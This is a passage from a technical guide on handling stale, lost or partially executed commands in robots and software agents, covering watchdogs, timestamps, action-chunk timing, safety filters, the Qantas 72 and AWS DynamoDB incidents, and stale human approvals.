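where φ is a factor between 0 and 1. Setting φ to 0 gives the zero strategy and setting it to 1 gives hold. With φ = 0.5, four losses in a row leave about 6% of the original input.

*Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation* (Zacchia Lun, Smarra and D'Innocenzo, 2025) tested this method in simulation on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The controller sent 12 commands a second over a wireless link that had interference from Wi-Fi and lost about 9% of them.

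The best factor depended on what the team measured. The average cost was lowest with zero, at 0.0005. It was 0.0007 with φ = 0.5, 0.005 with φ = 0.9 and 0.52 with hold, which is about a thousand times the cost with zero. The team's stability measure has to be below 1, and lower values mean that disturbances die out faster. It was lowest with φ = 0.921, at 0.980, compared with 0.984 with zero and 0.993 with hold. However, the average cost with φ = 0.921 was about 15 times that with zero. The results rule out a pure hold for this pendulum, but the choice among the smaller factors depends on whether the designer cares more about the average cost or about recovering from long gaps.

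The simulated pendulum recovered even after 16 lost commands in a row. But before recovering, it left the range of angles in which the simplified model is valid, so a real pendulum might well have fallen over.

Scaling makes sense only when zero is a harmless value. If an arm is at 90 degrees and the controller multiplies its position command by 0.9 in every cycle, the arm swings towards its zero position. Scaling works for the example robot's base, but it lengthens the stopping distance. To stay within its braking limit of 1 m/s², the base can lose at most 2% of its speed in the first 20 ms cycle. With the resulting factor of 0.98, it would travel almost another metre, much of it at low speed, whereas braking at a steady 1 m/s² takes half a metre.

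### A held value on Qantas flight 72

A designer can also hold a value at full strength for a limited time. The design needs care at the point when the hold ends, as an accident on 7 October 2008 showed. The accident involved a held sensor value rather than a held command, but the logic is similar.

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on Qantas flight 72, explains how the Airbus A330's flight control computers used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Three separate units measured it, and the computers normally used the average of the measurements from the first two. If one of those two measurements differed greatly from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

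This worked well for a single false reading. But one of the units began to produce short bursts of wrong data, or spikes, and the method did not work for several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because a spike that arrived as the memorised value expired could get through to the calculation. Two minutes after the unit's fault began, the computers responded to spikes by commanding the nose down.

The command lasted less than two seconds. The aircraft pitched down to about 8.4 degrees and lost 650 feet, throwing almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members. Twelve of the injured were seriously hurt. Less than three minutes later the computers commanded a second, milder pitch-down. The crew diverted and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

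In more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, the ATSB knew of no other case in which this weakness had led to a pitch-down command. That rate was within the limit that the certification rules set for an event of this severity. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had not revealed the weakness, because nobody had fully considered what frequent spikes from one unit would do.

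Airbus stopped using the 1.2-second memorised value instead of changing how long it was held, according to the ATSB's safety issue page (ATSB, 2011). The redesigned computers monitor whether each unit's readings are consistent over time, and if a unit fails this check, they reject its air data for the rest of the flight. This allows for the chance that a unit that has just been wrong may be wrong again, whereas the old method handled every spike as a separate, brief problem.

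### How far a robot travels after its last command

The usual way to limit how long a controller repeats the last command is a watchdog, a timer that triggers the fallback when no new command arrives within a set time. Until the timer runs out, the controller generally keeps using the last command. With a watchdog on velocity commands, the controller therefore holds the last velocity briefly and then switches to zero.

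The timeout T adds to the stopping distance in the same way as a delay in the brakes, because the robot keeps driving at speed v until the watchdog fires. The total distance after the last command is

d = vT + v²/2a

At 1.0 m/s, the example robot travels 1.0 m with a 0.5 s timeout and 2.5 m with a 2 s timeout, plus the distance it covers while the brakes engage.

A designer can also use the formula to find the longest acceptable timeout or the highest safe speed. If the robot must stop within 0.8 m, the longest acceptable timeout at full speed is 0.3 s. If the timeout is fixed at 0.5 s and the robot is 20 cm from the staircase, it can drive no faster than about 0.3 m/s. A single timeout for every speed is therefore either too long at high speed or shorter than necessary at low speed.

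In ROS 2, ros2_control's *diff_drive_controller* drives bases that steer by turning two wheels at different speeds. Its documentation gives a default timeout of 0.5 s, after which the controller treats the command as stale and stops the base. At this default, the example robot would need a clear metre in front of it at all times. The controller can also limit how quickly the speed changes, but these limits are unset by default. Without them, the commanded speed can drop from 1.0 m/s to zero in one step, which may tip over a tall robot or spill the cup.

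#### Short timeouts and bad links

A shorter timeout reduces the distance the robot travels on an old command, but makes it stop more often for harmless gaps. Losses tend to come in bursts, so the average loss rate alone is not enough to estimate how often. Zacchia Lun and colleagues simulated their link in 1,000 batches of 2,000 one-minute runs each. More than 90% of the batches contained a gap of at least nine lost commands in a row. If the losses had been independent, at the same 9% rate, fewer than one batch in a thousand would have contained such a gap. At 12 commands a second, nine losses in a row leave the robot without a command for at least 0.75 seconds, long enough to trigger a 0.5-second watchdog. Engineers should therefore measure the gaps on the actual network, in the places where the robot will drive.

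A watchdog can also fail to react to a nearly useless link. Suppose the example robot's base should receive 50 commands a second, but only one in 20 gets through. A command arrives every 0.4 s, so a 0.5-second watchdog never fires, although the robot is driving almost entirely on repeated commands. This resembles the weakness on flight 72 because each gap looks brief on its own. Counting the losses over the past few seconds would reveal the problem, and the robot could then slow down or stop until the link improves.

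A fallback must not depend on the part whose failure triggers it, so the watchdog must run outside the planning program. Only a valid command should reset its timer. Otherwise, a model that sends 50 malformed replies a second will keep resetting the timer, and the base will keep driving at its last valid speed.

### Why a command can be new and old at the same time

A basic watchdog measures the time since the last command arrived, which can be much shorter than the time since the sender issued it. Suppose a congested network delays every command by two seconds but still delivers 50 a second. The watchdog never fires because commands keep arriving on time. At full speed, the robot is obeying commands meant for a position two metres behind it. If the network instead holds commands back and then delivers them together, the robot may carry out an old order to drive after the operator has told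 it to stop.

If each command carries a timestamp, the controller can calculate the command's real age and reject it if it is too old. An older version of the ros2_control documentation describes a setting that makes the controller do this. Developers could turn the setting off and send commands without timestamps, but a ROS changelog records that the unstamped option was later removed.

The navigation software Nav2 also gained an option for timestamped velocity commands. *Twist Stamped for Velocity Commands in NAV2*, the forum post that announced it, gives detecting stale commands as one of the reasons. It also warns developers not to let their programs drop the timestamps or replace them with invalid ones. If a relay program writes the current time on every message it forwards, a two-second-old command looks new. ROS cannot prevent this, because a program can write any value in the timestamp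 field, as an answer in *How to obtain time stamps for messages with no header* points out.

#### Whose clock to use

A timestamp helps only if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. If the operator's clock runs two seconds ahead of the robot's, a two-second-old command appears new, and if it runs two seconds behind, the robot rejects every command.

A participant in a 2026 forum discussion, *Stop "Ghost Commands" on Bad Wi-Fi*, described a way around this problem for remotely driven robots. The robot marks each video frame with the time on its own clock. The operator's computer sends this time back with the next command, and the robot compares it with the current time. If the frame is more than, for example, 500 ms old, the robot ignores the command. Both times come from the robot's clock, so the operator's clock does not matter. The frame's age includes all the delay between the camera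 recording the scene and the command arriving.

The same method suits a robot that a model controls. A model may need a second or more to turn an image into a command. The software should stamp the command with the time of the image, because stamping it when the model finishes would leave out that delay. A robot that rejects commands older than 0.5 s would then reject nearly all commands from even the fastest of Peng and colleagues' models, which typically took 1.7 s. It would be right to reject them if they set the robot's speed. Such a slow model should instead choose a destination or a route, which stays valid for longer, and leave the speed to a faster controller.

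*AI Flight Integrity Observer*, a 2026 announcement of a monitoring tool for drones, describes how an onboard computer running planning or vision models may send commands late or irregularly under heavy load, even though every message is correctly formatted. Late commands can destabilize a drone, because each correction responds to a tilt that has since changed.

#### The ghost-command proposal

The forum discussion began with a proposal for another way to catch stale commands, which the poster called "ghost commands". The poster's program, ros2_kinematic_guard, sat between the sender and the robot's controller. It compared the last two commands with the robot's last two measurements of its own motion and calculated a score based on timing, acceleration and how well the commands fitted the measured motion. When the score got too high, the program stopped the robot, discarded the old commands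 and waited for fresh ones. It ran 20 times a second, so it could usually react within about 50 ms.

Another participant objected that an instant stop is not safe for many robots, and another recommended using the video timestamps. A ros2_control developer said the project's controllers for mobile bases already drop timestamped commands that are too old, set the output to zero when no fresh command arrives, and can limit acceleration.

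The author first defended the program as an extra layer for robots whose controllers lack these functions. Later in the thread, the author called the attempt to duplicate these functions with hard stops "an architectural mistake" and changed the program so that it only reports when a robot's motion does not match its commands.

The objections were sound for robots with a good controller, since a second program that can stop the robot adds another way for it to stop at the wrong moment. They are weaker for older bases that accept only commands without timestamps, which the author also wanted to protect. The options for those bases are to add a check in front of the base, replace its driver, or keep the sender on the same computer as the controller. The author's demonstration used a simulated robot and artificial network faults, so it offers little evidence of how often the guard would stop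 a real robot unnecessarily.

### Expiry times in drones and legged robots

A watchdog can work correctly and still miss a failure, as in PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles. In PX4's Offboard mode, an outside computer sends setpoints, which are target values such as a position, speed or tilt angle. According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, the autopilot must receive a signal at least twice a second showing that this computer is still running. If the signal stops for longer than a configured timeout, PX4 leaves Offboard mode and lands or takes another action the operator chose in advance.

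PX4 uses a different sign of life depending on the connection. With MAVLink, a common message format for drones, the setpoints are the signal, so PX4 triggers the fallback when the computer stops sending them. PX4 ignores certain malformed tilt commands and does not count them as a signal. With ROS 2, the signal is a separate message, and PX4 does not trigger the fallback if only the setpoints stop. If one part of the outside program sends the signal and another computes the setpoints, the first can keep the drone in Offboard mode indefinitely after the second freezes. The drone may then hover in place if its last setpoint was a position, or keep flying if it was a speed.

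#### A library that kept the drone flying

Software between the sender and the autopilot can keep the watchdog from triggering, even when the watchdog monitors the setpoints themselves. A user of MAVSDK, a library for controlling drones, reported this in *Offboard mode is not dropped*. The user's computer sent a position about 20 times a second until another program that it depended on crashed. The user expected the drone to return to its starting point, but it kept flying straight. MAVSDK had saved the last setpoint and was resending it every 0.05 s, so PX4 kept receiving what looked like a healthy stream.

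The resending was deliberate. In *Offboard mode*, a thread on the PX4 forum, a MAVSDK developer told Dunk that it made the library easier to use, because many people had struggled with having to keep sending setpoints. Dunk's drones received commands for their angle of tilt, which makes repeating the last command especially risky. A drone that stays tilted by 10 degrees and keeps its height accelerates sideways at about 1.7 m/s². Without air resistance, a drone starting from rest would move 3.5 m in two seconds and reach 3.5 m/s.

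Dunk was willing to accept resending for a very short time, to cover one or a few missed setpoints, and proposed that the library limit how long it resends. The developer declined because most users would not expect such a limit, and recommended attaching a timestamp to each setpoint and leaving Offboard mode when the setpoint became too old. Another team had already modified its copy of the library to send each setpoint only once, so that a crash would trigger PX4's own fallback. The developer later agreed that an option to send setpoints only once would be good.

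The example robot's arm needs a command every 20 ms and the model cannot supply one that often, so some program has to resend the last command between the model's commands. That program should pass on the age of the original command with each copy and stop resending when the command expires. If it makes every copy look new, each later watchdog checks only whether the resending program is running.

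#### Putting the deadline in the command

Some robots have no time limit for certain commands. In Menlo's *Robot Control*, the documentation for a humanoid robot, a velocity command stays in force until the user sends a new one, changes the mode or shuts the motion down. Menlo notes that the robot's 200 ms timeout for streamed trajectory data does not apply to velocity commands. The programmer therefore has to send only one message to keep the robot walking, but the robot would also keep walking if its operator lost the connection, unless something else stopped it. At 0.5 m/s, the speed in Menlo's example, it would cover 30 m in the first minute.

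Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot uses the opposite rule. A velocity command in *basic command.proto*, a file that defines the robot's messages, must include an end time. Programs that control the joints directly must also set one, and the company's *Joint Control API (Beta)* says this is to prevent "runaway commands". The end time uses the robot's clock, so the sender must first synchronize its own clock with the robot's.

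An end time handles delays better than a timer that starts when the command arrives. Suppose a program tells a robot to walk for 0.5 s and the command arrives 0.4 s late. With an end time, the robot walks for only the remaining 0.1 s. If the command arrives 2 s late, the end time has already passed, so the robot doesn't walk. With the timer, the robot would walk for the full 0.5 s in both cases.

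A program can still set the end time an hour ahead to avoid sending regular updates. That command is almost as dangerous as one with no limit, so a robot's controller should also cap how far ahead the end time may be. Spot has a second safeguard, a software stop that Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* describes as another keep-alive mechanism. The program in control has to maintain this keep-alive separately from the movement commands.

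## Limiting how long queued actions stay valid

A single velocity command needs only one end time, but a slow model usually sends many actions at once, and the later ones can be out of date before the robot reaches them. *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) notes that large vision-language-action models often take hundreds of milliseconds to respond. That is far too slow to compute each of a robot arm's commands separately.

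Instead, the model predicts an action chunk, perhaps a second of movement, from one camera image. The controller queues these actions and sends one to the arm every 20 ms while the model computes the next chunk. The arm moves without pauses, but the queued actions don't account for anything that happens after the image is taken. If someone moves the cup, the arm keeps reaching for the cup's old position.

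### How old the last action can be

Sendai and colleagues describe the timing with three numbers, all counted in control steps. H is the number of actions in a chunk. The delay d is the time from an observation to the arrival of the chunk based on it:

d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋

Here δ is the time for inference and communication, Δt is the length of one control step, and the brackets mean rounding down. The execution horizon e is the number of actions that the controller uses from each chunk before it switches to the next. To keep the arm supplied with actions, the numbers must satisfy

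d ≤ e ≤ H − d

The lower bound holds because the model computes only one chunk at a time. If the controller used fewer than d actions from each chunk, it would need new chunks faster than the model can produce them. The upper bound holds because d steps have passed by the time a chunk arrives, so its first d actions are out of date and only H − d remain to execute.

Suppose the arm's chunks have H = 50 actions of 20 ms each, and the delay is 200 ms. Then d = 10, and e must lie between 10 and 40. With e = 25 and the first action numbered 0, the controller skips actions 0 to 9 and executes actions 10 to 34. Action 34 starts 34 × 20 = 680 ms after the observation. In that time, a cup that someone slides along the table at 0.5 m/s moves 34 cm. Sendai and colleagues give the worst case as d + e steps, or 700 ms, which is when action 34 ends.

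| e | Actions executed | Age of the observation when each action starts | Requests to the model per second | Actions left if the next chunk is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 19 | 200 to 380 ms | 5 | 30 |
| 25 | 10 to 34 | 200 to 680 ms | 2 | 15 |
| 40 | 10 to 49 | 200 to 980 ms | 1.25 | 0 |

A smaller e keeps the actions fresher and leaves more in reserve, but the model has to run more often. The age can't fall below the delay, whatever the value of e. The condition also requires H to be at least 2d, so with 50 actions the model can take at most 500 ms. Because the formula rounds down, a delay of 219 ms also gives d = 10, although the chunk arrives almost a full step later. Rounding up is safer, as is calculating d from a slow response time rather than an average one.

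Longer horizons and delays both reduced success in Sendai and colleagues' simulated manipulation tasks. With no delay, the robot succeeded in 81.8% of runs at a horizon of e = 10 and 72.2% at e = 50. With e = 40 and a delay of 10 steps, it succeeded in 64.4%. Adding a small network that corrects each queued action using the latest camera image raised success under that delay to 84.2%.

In *PACT-VLA*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that generates four candidate chunks from the old image and, one step before the switch, picks the one that best fits a new image. In simulated tasks such as throwing and balancing, with chunks of eight actions, a controller that switched to each chunk on arrival succeeded in 75.1% of runs with a delay of one step and 48.9% with a delay of four, the longest that eight actions can cover. Choosing among candidates gave 77.2% at four steps. On three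 tasks with a real robot, it raised success from 60% to 82%.

Both methods make old actions more useful, but neither limits how old those actions can be. They also work only if the new image was captured recently.

### When the queue runs out

An empty queue counts as a missing command, so the defaults for single commands apply, which are zero velocity for the base and hold for the arm and gripper. However, the arm can't stop instantly if it is moving fast when the last action ends.

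Suppose the gripper is moving at 0.5 m/s, which is 1 cm per action, and can slow down at 2 m/s². It needs v²/2a = 6.25 cm to stop. To stop on the planned path, it must start braking when about seven actions remain. With e = 25, 15 actions remain when the next chunk is due, so the controller can wait another eight steps, or 160 ms, before braking.

The controller also needs an age limit that does not depend on how many actions are left. If the designers decide that the arm may not act on images more than 500 ms old when people are nearby, it has to stop when the image reaches that age, even though almost half the chunk is unused.

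Like the setpoints that MAVSDK kept resending, queued commands can hide a crash, so the watchdog should monitor the arrival of new chunks rather than the commands themselves. A stop command must also empty the queue, or the arm may carry out the remaining actions as soon as somebody releases the stop.

*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives similar rules for a software agent that plays video games and sends one input every 200 ms. Let L be the time the model takes to reply, P the time the queued actions will last when the agent requests a new chunk, and C the time the new chunk will last. If L is constant, the agent never runs out of actions as long as P ≥ L and C ≥ L.

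If the model takes three seconds to reply, the queue must hold at least 15 actions when the agent sends the request. The agent adds new actions at the end and never replaces the old ones, so it must finish all 15 before it can respond to a new obstacle. A longer queue protects against slow replies but makes the agent slower to react.

In this system, only a valid reply refills the queue. When the queue is empty, the agent waits while the game continues, so it may lose the game, but nobody is hurt. Qiu and colleagues got better results by having a model write a program between attempts and letting that program choose every action from the latest screen. This approach averaged 47.8% progress on the tasks, compared with 30.9% for a model that acted through the queue. The comparison is uneven because the first figure counts the best of up to eight attempts, while the second counts a single, longer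 attempt. Still, the result supports leaving fast decisions to ordinary code where possible.

### Discarding actions whose time has passed

When a chunk of actions arrives 200 ms after its camera image, the controller can start with the first action, which is now 200 ms out of date, or skip to the action planned for the present. *DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options using a small vision-language-action model that picks up moving objects. The robot takes 25 steps per second, and the model needs 0.226 s, or about six steps, to produce a chunk that covers 20 steps. The controller measures the delay each time, discards the actions for steps that have already passed and executes the rest.

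In 1,800 simulated trials, the robot succeeded 47.06% of the time when it discarded the outdated actions and 39.72% when it began with the first of them. Two methods that smooth the change from one chunk to the next, without discarding anything, made the motion slightly less jerky but hardly changed the success rate (39.72% and 39.83%). A smoothly moving arm may therefore still be following outdated actions.

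The team then delayed each finished chunk by a few extra steps. A chunk has to cover the delay twice, once for the actions the controller discards and once for the wait until the next chunk. A 20-step chunk therefore allows a total delay of at most 10 steps.

| Extra delay | Total delay | Steps the chunk must cover | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps (80 ms) | 8 | 16 | 47.06% |
| 4 steps (160 ms) | 10 | 20 | 47.06% |
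| 6 steps (240 ms) | 12 | 24 | 44.44% |
| 8 steps (320 ms) | 14 | 28 | 41.94% |

Success fell only when the chunks became too short to cover the delay. It is surprising that the first 160 ms of delay had no effect, because an object moving at 0.75 m/s, the top speed in training, travels 12 cm in that time. Xie and colleagues explain why the robot did not have to wait for actions, but not why the older images did no harm. Even after the controller discards the outdated actions, the remaining ones depend on the model's prediction of where the object will go.

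The method is also less useful for slow models. The team added it to two existing VLAs and had them compute the next chunk during execution. Success rose from 12.67% to 25.56% for SmolVLA but only from 11.06% to 15.89% for the larger and slower π0.5.

### Telling a late camera image from a frozen one

So far, we have assumed that timestamps show how old each image is. But a faulty camera driver might send the same image repeatedly with a new timestamp each time. The model would then keep producing new chunks from an old image, and the queue would never run out.

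*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) detects old images by comparing them with the arm's joint measurements and recent actions. If the joints have moved but the gripper has stayed in the same place in the image, the image is probably old. If the joints have not moved either, the program should expect a still image. Checking only whether the image has changed could wrongly stop the task when the arm is waiting for someone to move out of the way, because that also produces a series of nearly identical images.

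When images arrive late but in order, they show the gripper moving later than the joint measurements do. ActFovea estimates the delay and shifts the image so that the gripper appears closer to its current position. It then requests a new chunk of actions from the model, checks whether the movement is plausible, and may slow the movement down or execute fewer of the chunk's actions.

When the image freezes, ActFovea has nothing recent to correct, so it holds the arm still and keeps the gripper's last command. It does this immediately if there is strong evidence that the image is a repeat, and otherwise after a set number of old images in a row. It releases the hold only after enough fresh images arrive.

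The tests covered 40 simulated tasks using the VLA π0, with 2,000 runs per condition. When images were three frames late, the robot succeeded in 76.2% of runs without protection and 86.0% with ActFovea. A simpler program that held the arm whenever images were old or repeated never succeeded, because the constant delay kept triggering it. Asking the model for new chunks more often gave a success rate of 70.7%, which is worse than no protection.

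When the image froze, ActFovea stopped the robot in all 2,000 runs, after an average of two more small actions. With the hold switched off, the robot carried out an average of 259 actions after the program detected the fault.

The simpler program held still in 96.55% of its decisions, but Yu and colleagues classed all its runs as unprotected failures because it never formally ended the task. That label probably makes the program look more dangerous than it was, though a robot that waits forever without reporting a fault is still not much use.

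With a working camera, the robot succeeded in 93.8% of runs with ActFovea and 93.0% without it, so false alarms cannot have caused many failures. ActFovea may reverse the arm slightly before holding its position, which is questionable because the program has no current image of what is behind the arm. Yu and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee against collisions.

### When an old plan is provably safe

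An old plan can be safe to follow if the robot has already checked that it ends in a safe state. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses this idea in a predictive safety filter, which sits between a learned controller and the robot.

At each step, the learned controller requests an input u_L. The filter then searches for a plan of N inputs, u₀ to u_{N−1}, that solves the following problem:

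minimize ‖u_L − u₀‖

subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), x_i ∈ X, u_i ∈ U, x_N ∈ S

Here x₀ is the robot's current state, and f is a model of how inputs change the state. X and U are the sets of permitted states and inputs. S, the terminal safe set, contains states from which a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The filter applies only the first input, u₀. If the requested input u_L is safe, the filter passes it unchanged (u₀ = u_L).

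At the next step, the filter searches again for a full-length plan. If it finds none, it searches for a plan one step shorter. The rest of the previous plan solves this shorter problem, so the robot still has a safe way to reach S. If the full-length searches keep failing, the robot eventually reaches S, and the known controller takes over.

For the example robot's base, S could consist of standing still with the brakes on. At 1.0 m/s, a plan could be one 20 ms step at the requested speed, which covers 2 cm, followed by 50 cm of braking. The filter accepts this step if the next 52 cm are clear. If the planner then crashes, the robot follows the braking part of the plan. An ordinary action chunk does not end with braking, so its last action may leave the arm moving at full speed towards someone's hand.

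The same argument can apply to cars. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), each plan has a short intended part and a fail-safe part that leads to a safe state. If the planner cannot verify a new plan, the car switches to the fail-safe part of the previous one. The robot in *Provably Safe Stein Variational Clarity-Aware Informative Planning* (2025) likewise keeps following its previous plan when none of the new candidates is safe.

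#### What the proof assumes

As with the Simplex architecture, the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the robot. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the guarantee also depends on the filter's assumptions about uncertainty and on its safe set.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's basic filter keeps the robot within the states and inputs for which they assume the model is perfect. Their full version allows for errors in a model learned from data by tightening the limits along the plan, and it guarantees safety with a chosen probability. They tested it on a simulated pendulum.

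Disturbances such as a push or a gust of wind must also stay within the margin that the filter allows. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a way to bring the system back after an unexpected disturbance has pushed it past a limit, but the robot may already have hit something by then.

The robot must be able to stay in the terminal set, a condition that *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) also states. Requiring every plan to end at a standstill limits the robot's speed. If the plan covers only half a second and the base brakes at 1 m/s², the robot cannot drive much faster than 0.5 m/s.

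The assumption about moving obstacles is probably the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a person is walking towards the example robot at 1.5 m/s. The robot needs 1.02 s to complete its step and brake, and the person covers 1.53 m in that time. The plan is therefore safe only if they start at least 2.05 m apart, but a check that treats the person as stationary would accept 0.52 m.

*Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) compares these two kinds of check for the same backup plan. If the robot checks only where an obstacle is now, its backup may lead into the space the obstacle is about to enter. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) is stricter and requires a car's fail-safe path to avoid every place other road users could reach in the worst case. This protects against wrong predictions but makes the car reject more plans in heavy traffic.

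### Clicking on a screen that keeps changing

A software agent's actions also go out of date. Some agents use programs through the graphical user interface (GUI), by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested what such an agent should do when the screen changes while the model is still generating its answer.

Response time alone did not explain the failures. An agent may miss a brief change because it took no screenshot at the time, or rely on an old screenshot when a newer one is available. The screen may also change after the agent has committed to an action but before the application receives it. Or the action may arrive too late. For example, one model took 5.3 s to click a notification that disappeared after 4 s.

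Chen and Wang compared three responses to a change. The agent could keep its original action, restart the model with a new screenshot, or update only the position of the click or the text to type. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model.

| What changes on the screen | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
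| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Restarting worked well when the screen changed once and then stayed the same. But it added as much as 6.1 s, during which the balloon kept moving. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, this delay made a click miss that would otherwise have hit it. Updating took a median of 1.2 ms, because a short program found the new position or code without calling the model again.

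Letting software change a value that the model has written is normally risky. Here it is justified because the model has chosen which balloon to click and the program only updates that balloon's position. The program must still find the right balloon. When several balloons were moving, it succeeded in 99 of 100 trials. With a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, updating the position raised success on the moving balloon from 0% to 69%.

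Updating doesn't help if the agent should now do something else. In another task, a trading signal reverses after two seconds, so the original action is wrong wherever the agent clicks, and the agent needs a new decision from the model. Chen and Wang also wrote a separate update routine for each task, so their results don't show how an agent could update its actions on an unfamiliar website.

A loading banner may well push a button down the page before the customer agent clicks it. When this happened in the tests, the original click missed in all 100 trials. On a real page, the click might hit a different button, such as "Delete". If the customer database has a programming interface, requesting the activation by name is safer than clicking on a position.

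### The AWS outage of October 2025

Ordinary programs can also carry out an old plan too late. On 19 and 20 October 2025, this disrupted many services in the Northern Virginia region of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how it happened.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs connect to it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of servers. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan of which servers to use. Three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans, so that if one fails, the others can continue.

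Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan already in use. It then worked through a list of endpoints, the names under which programs reach the service. This usually took very little time, but on 19 October the following happened:

1. One Enactor passed the check and started to apply its plan, but was unusually slow.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to all endpoints.
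3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional endpoint and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed all the addresses for the endpoint.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not find DynamoDB in the region. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but problems in other services continued until 2:20 p.m.

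The Enactors used transactions, so each endpoint received one complete plan even if two Enactors tried to update it at once. But that plan could still be out of date, because the first Enactor's check was no longer correct by the time it made the update. AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning the automation back on.

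### Checking at the moment of execution

To prevent this kind of error, the check has to be part of the update. Suppose plan 110 is in use and a slow program tries to apply plan 95. The program should send a single request to "apply plan 95 only if the current plan is older than 95". The server compares the numbers and makes any change in one operation, so no other program can change the plan in between. It would refuse this request because plan 110 is newer. Similarly, the clean-up should delete a plan only if no endpoint is using it. Either condition would have prevented the empty address list.

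The customer agent can use the same method. When it reads the new customer's record, it notes the version number, for example 7, and asks the server to activate the record only if it is still at version 7. If a colleague has since marked the customer as a duplicate, the record is at version 8 and the server rejects the request. The agent should then read the record again and decide again whether to activate it. If it just changes the 7 to an 8 and resends the request, the server could activate the duplicate anyway.

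A version number shows only whether that one record has changed, but the action may also depend on facts stored in other systems, such as the customer's consent to receive emails. The agent therefore also has to check the action's preconditions, the facts that must be true for the action to be right, immediately before it acts. Version checks can also be too strict, since correcting a phone number changes the version but is no reason to refuse the activation.

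A robot cannot combine its check and its action in this way, because nobody can lock a corridor the way a server locks a record. A person may step in front of the robot just after it checks that the path is clear. The robot therefore needs a safety margin that covers whatever could change before it stops.

### Approvals that are out of date

Human approvals can go stale, like queued actions. Suppose the customer agent finds 40 inactive records on Friday and asks a manager to approve deleting them. The manager approves on Monday, but two of the customers logged in over the weekend. If the agent deletes all 40, it deletes the records of two active customers. If it searches again and deletes whatever is inactive on Monday, it may delete records the manager never saw.

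The approval should therefore apply to the versions of those 40 records that the manager saw and expire after a set time. Just before each deletion, the server checks that the record is unchanged and the customer is still inactive. The agent can delete the 38 that pass and ask the manager about the other two.

How long an approval should last depends on how quickly the facts can change. A manager's approval of the welcome email's wording might stay valid for months. If an operator looks at a camera image and confirms that a robot may drive through a doorway, the confirmation may be out of date within seconds, so the robot should go only if its own sensors still show a clear doorway. The same applies to the Waymo cars that waited for remote assistants during the San Francisco blackout, because the traffic could change before an answer arrived.

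The manager may also withdraw the approval before the agent uses it. An agent that relies on the "yes" it saved on Monday will miss the withdrawal, so it has to check the approval system again just before it deletes anything.

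## Preventing half-finished actions and duplicate retries

A valid, current and approved command can still cause problems if only some of its steps take effect. The customer agent creates the record, activates it and sends the welcome email. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, about 5.9% of runs will not complete all three (1 − 0.98³).

In 1,000 runs, that makes 59 failures. If the agent stops as soon as a step fails, about 20 of them happen at the first step and leave nothing behind. The other 39 leave either an inactive record or an active customer who never got the email.

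### How an action ends up half done

Partial execution can result from model output that is only partly valid, such as the cut-off reply that gave the robot a base speed but no arm target. Software can detect this before the robot acts.

Execution can also stop between two steps because the network drops, a program crashes or somebody presses the stop button. Checking the command cannot prevent this, because nothing was wrong with it.

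The hardest case to notice is a tool that applies only some of its effects. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, note that a server may report success after a partial update. If a customer database saves a new record without its billing address and returns "OK", the agent has no reason to stop.

### When the valid steps are worse than none

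Suppose a model controlling a workshop saw sends a command to lower the guard, then another to start the saw. The validator rejects the first because its height value is out of range, but accepts the second. If the software skips the rejected command and runs the other, the saw starts with the guard up, whereas running both commands or neither would have been safe.

Skipping also makes the possible outcomes hard to review. If the software may skip any of an action's n steps, the action can end in 2ⁿ ways. If the software stops at the first failure, there are only n + 1 outcomes: no steps done, the first step done, the first two done, and so on. For ten steps, that is 1,024 outcomes compared with 11. A designer can check whether each of 11 outcomes is acceptable.

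Stopping at the first failure works only if the steps are in a good order. If lowering the guard comes before starting the saw, an interruption between the two steps can leave the guard down and the saw off, but in the reverse order it can leave the saw running with no guard.

Skipping an invalid step is justified when the steps are independent. If the agent has to send a report to three colleagues and one address is invalid, it should send the other two copies. One test is whether each step would still be right if it were the only one to take effect. Sending a report to one colleague passes this test, but starting the saw does not. Protective steps also pass, so a robot should brake if an otherwise broken reply contains a readable order to brake, as its fallback would probably do anyway.

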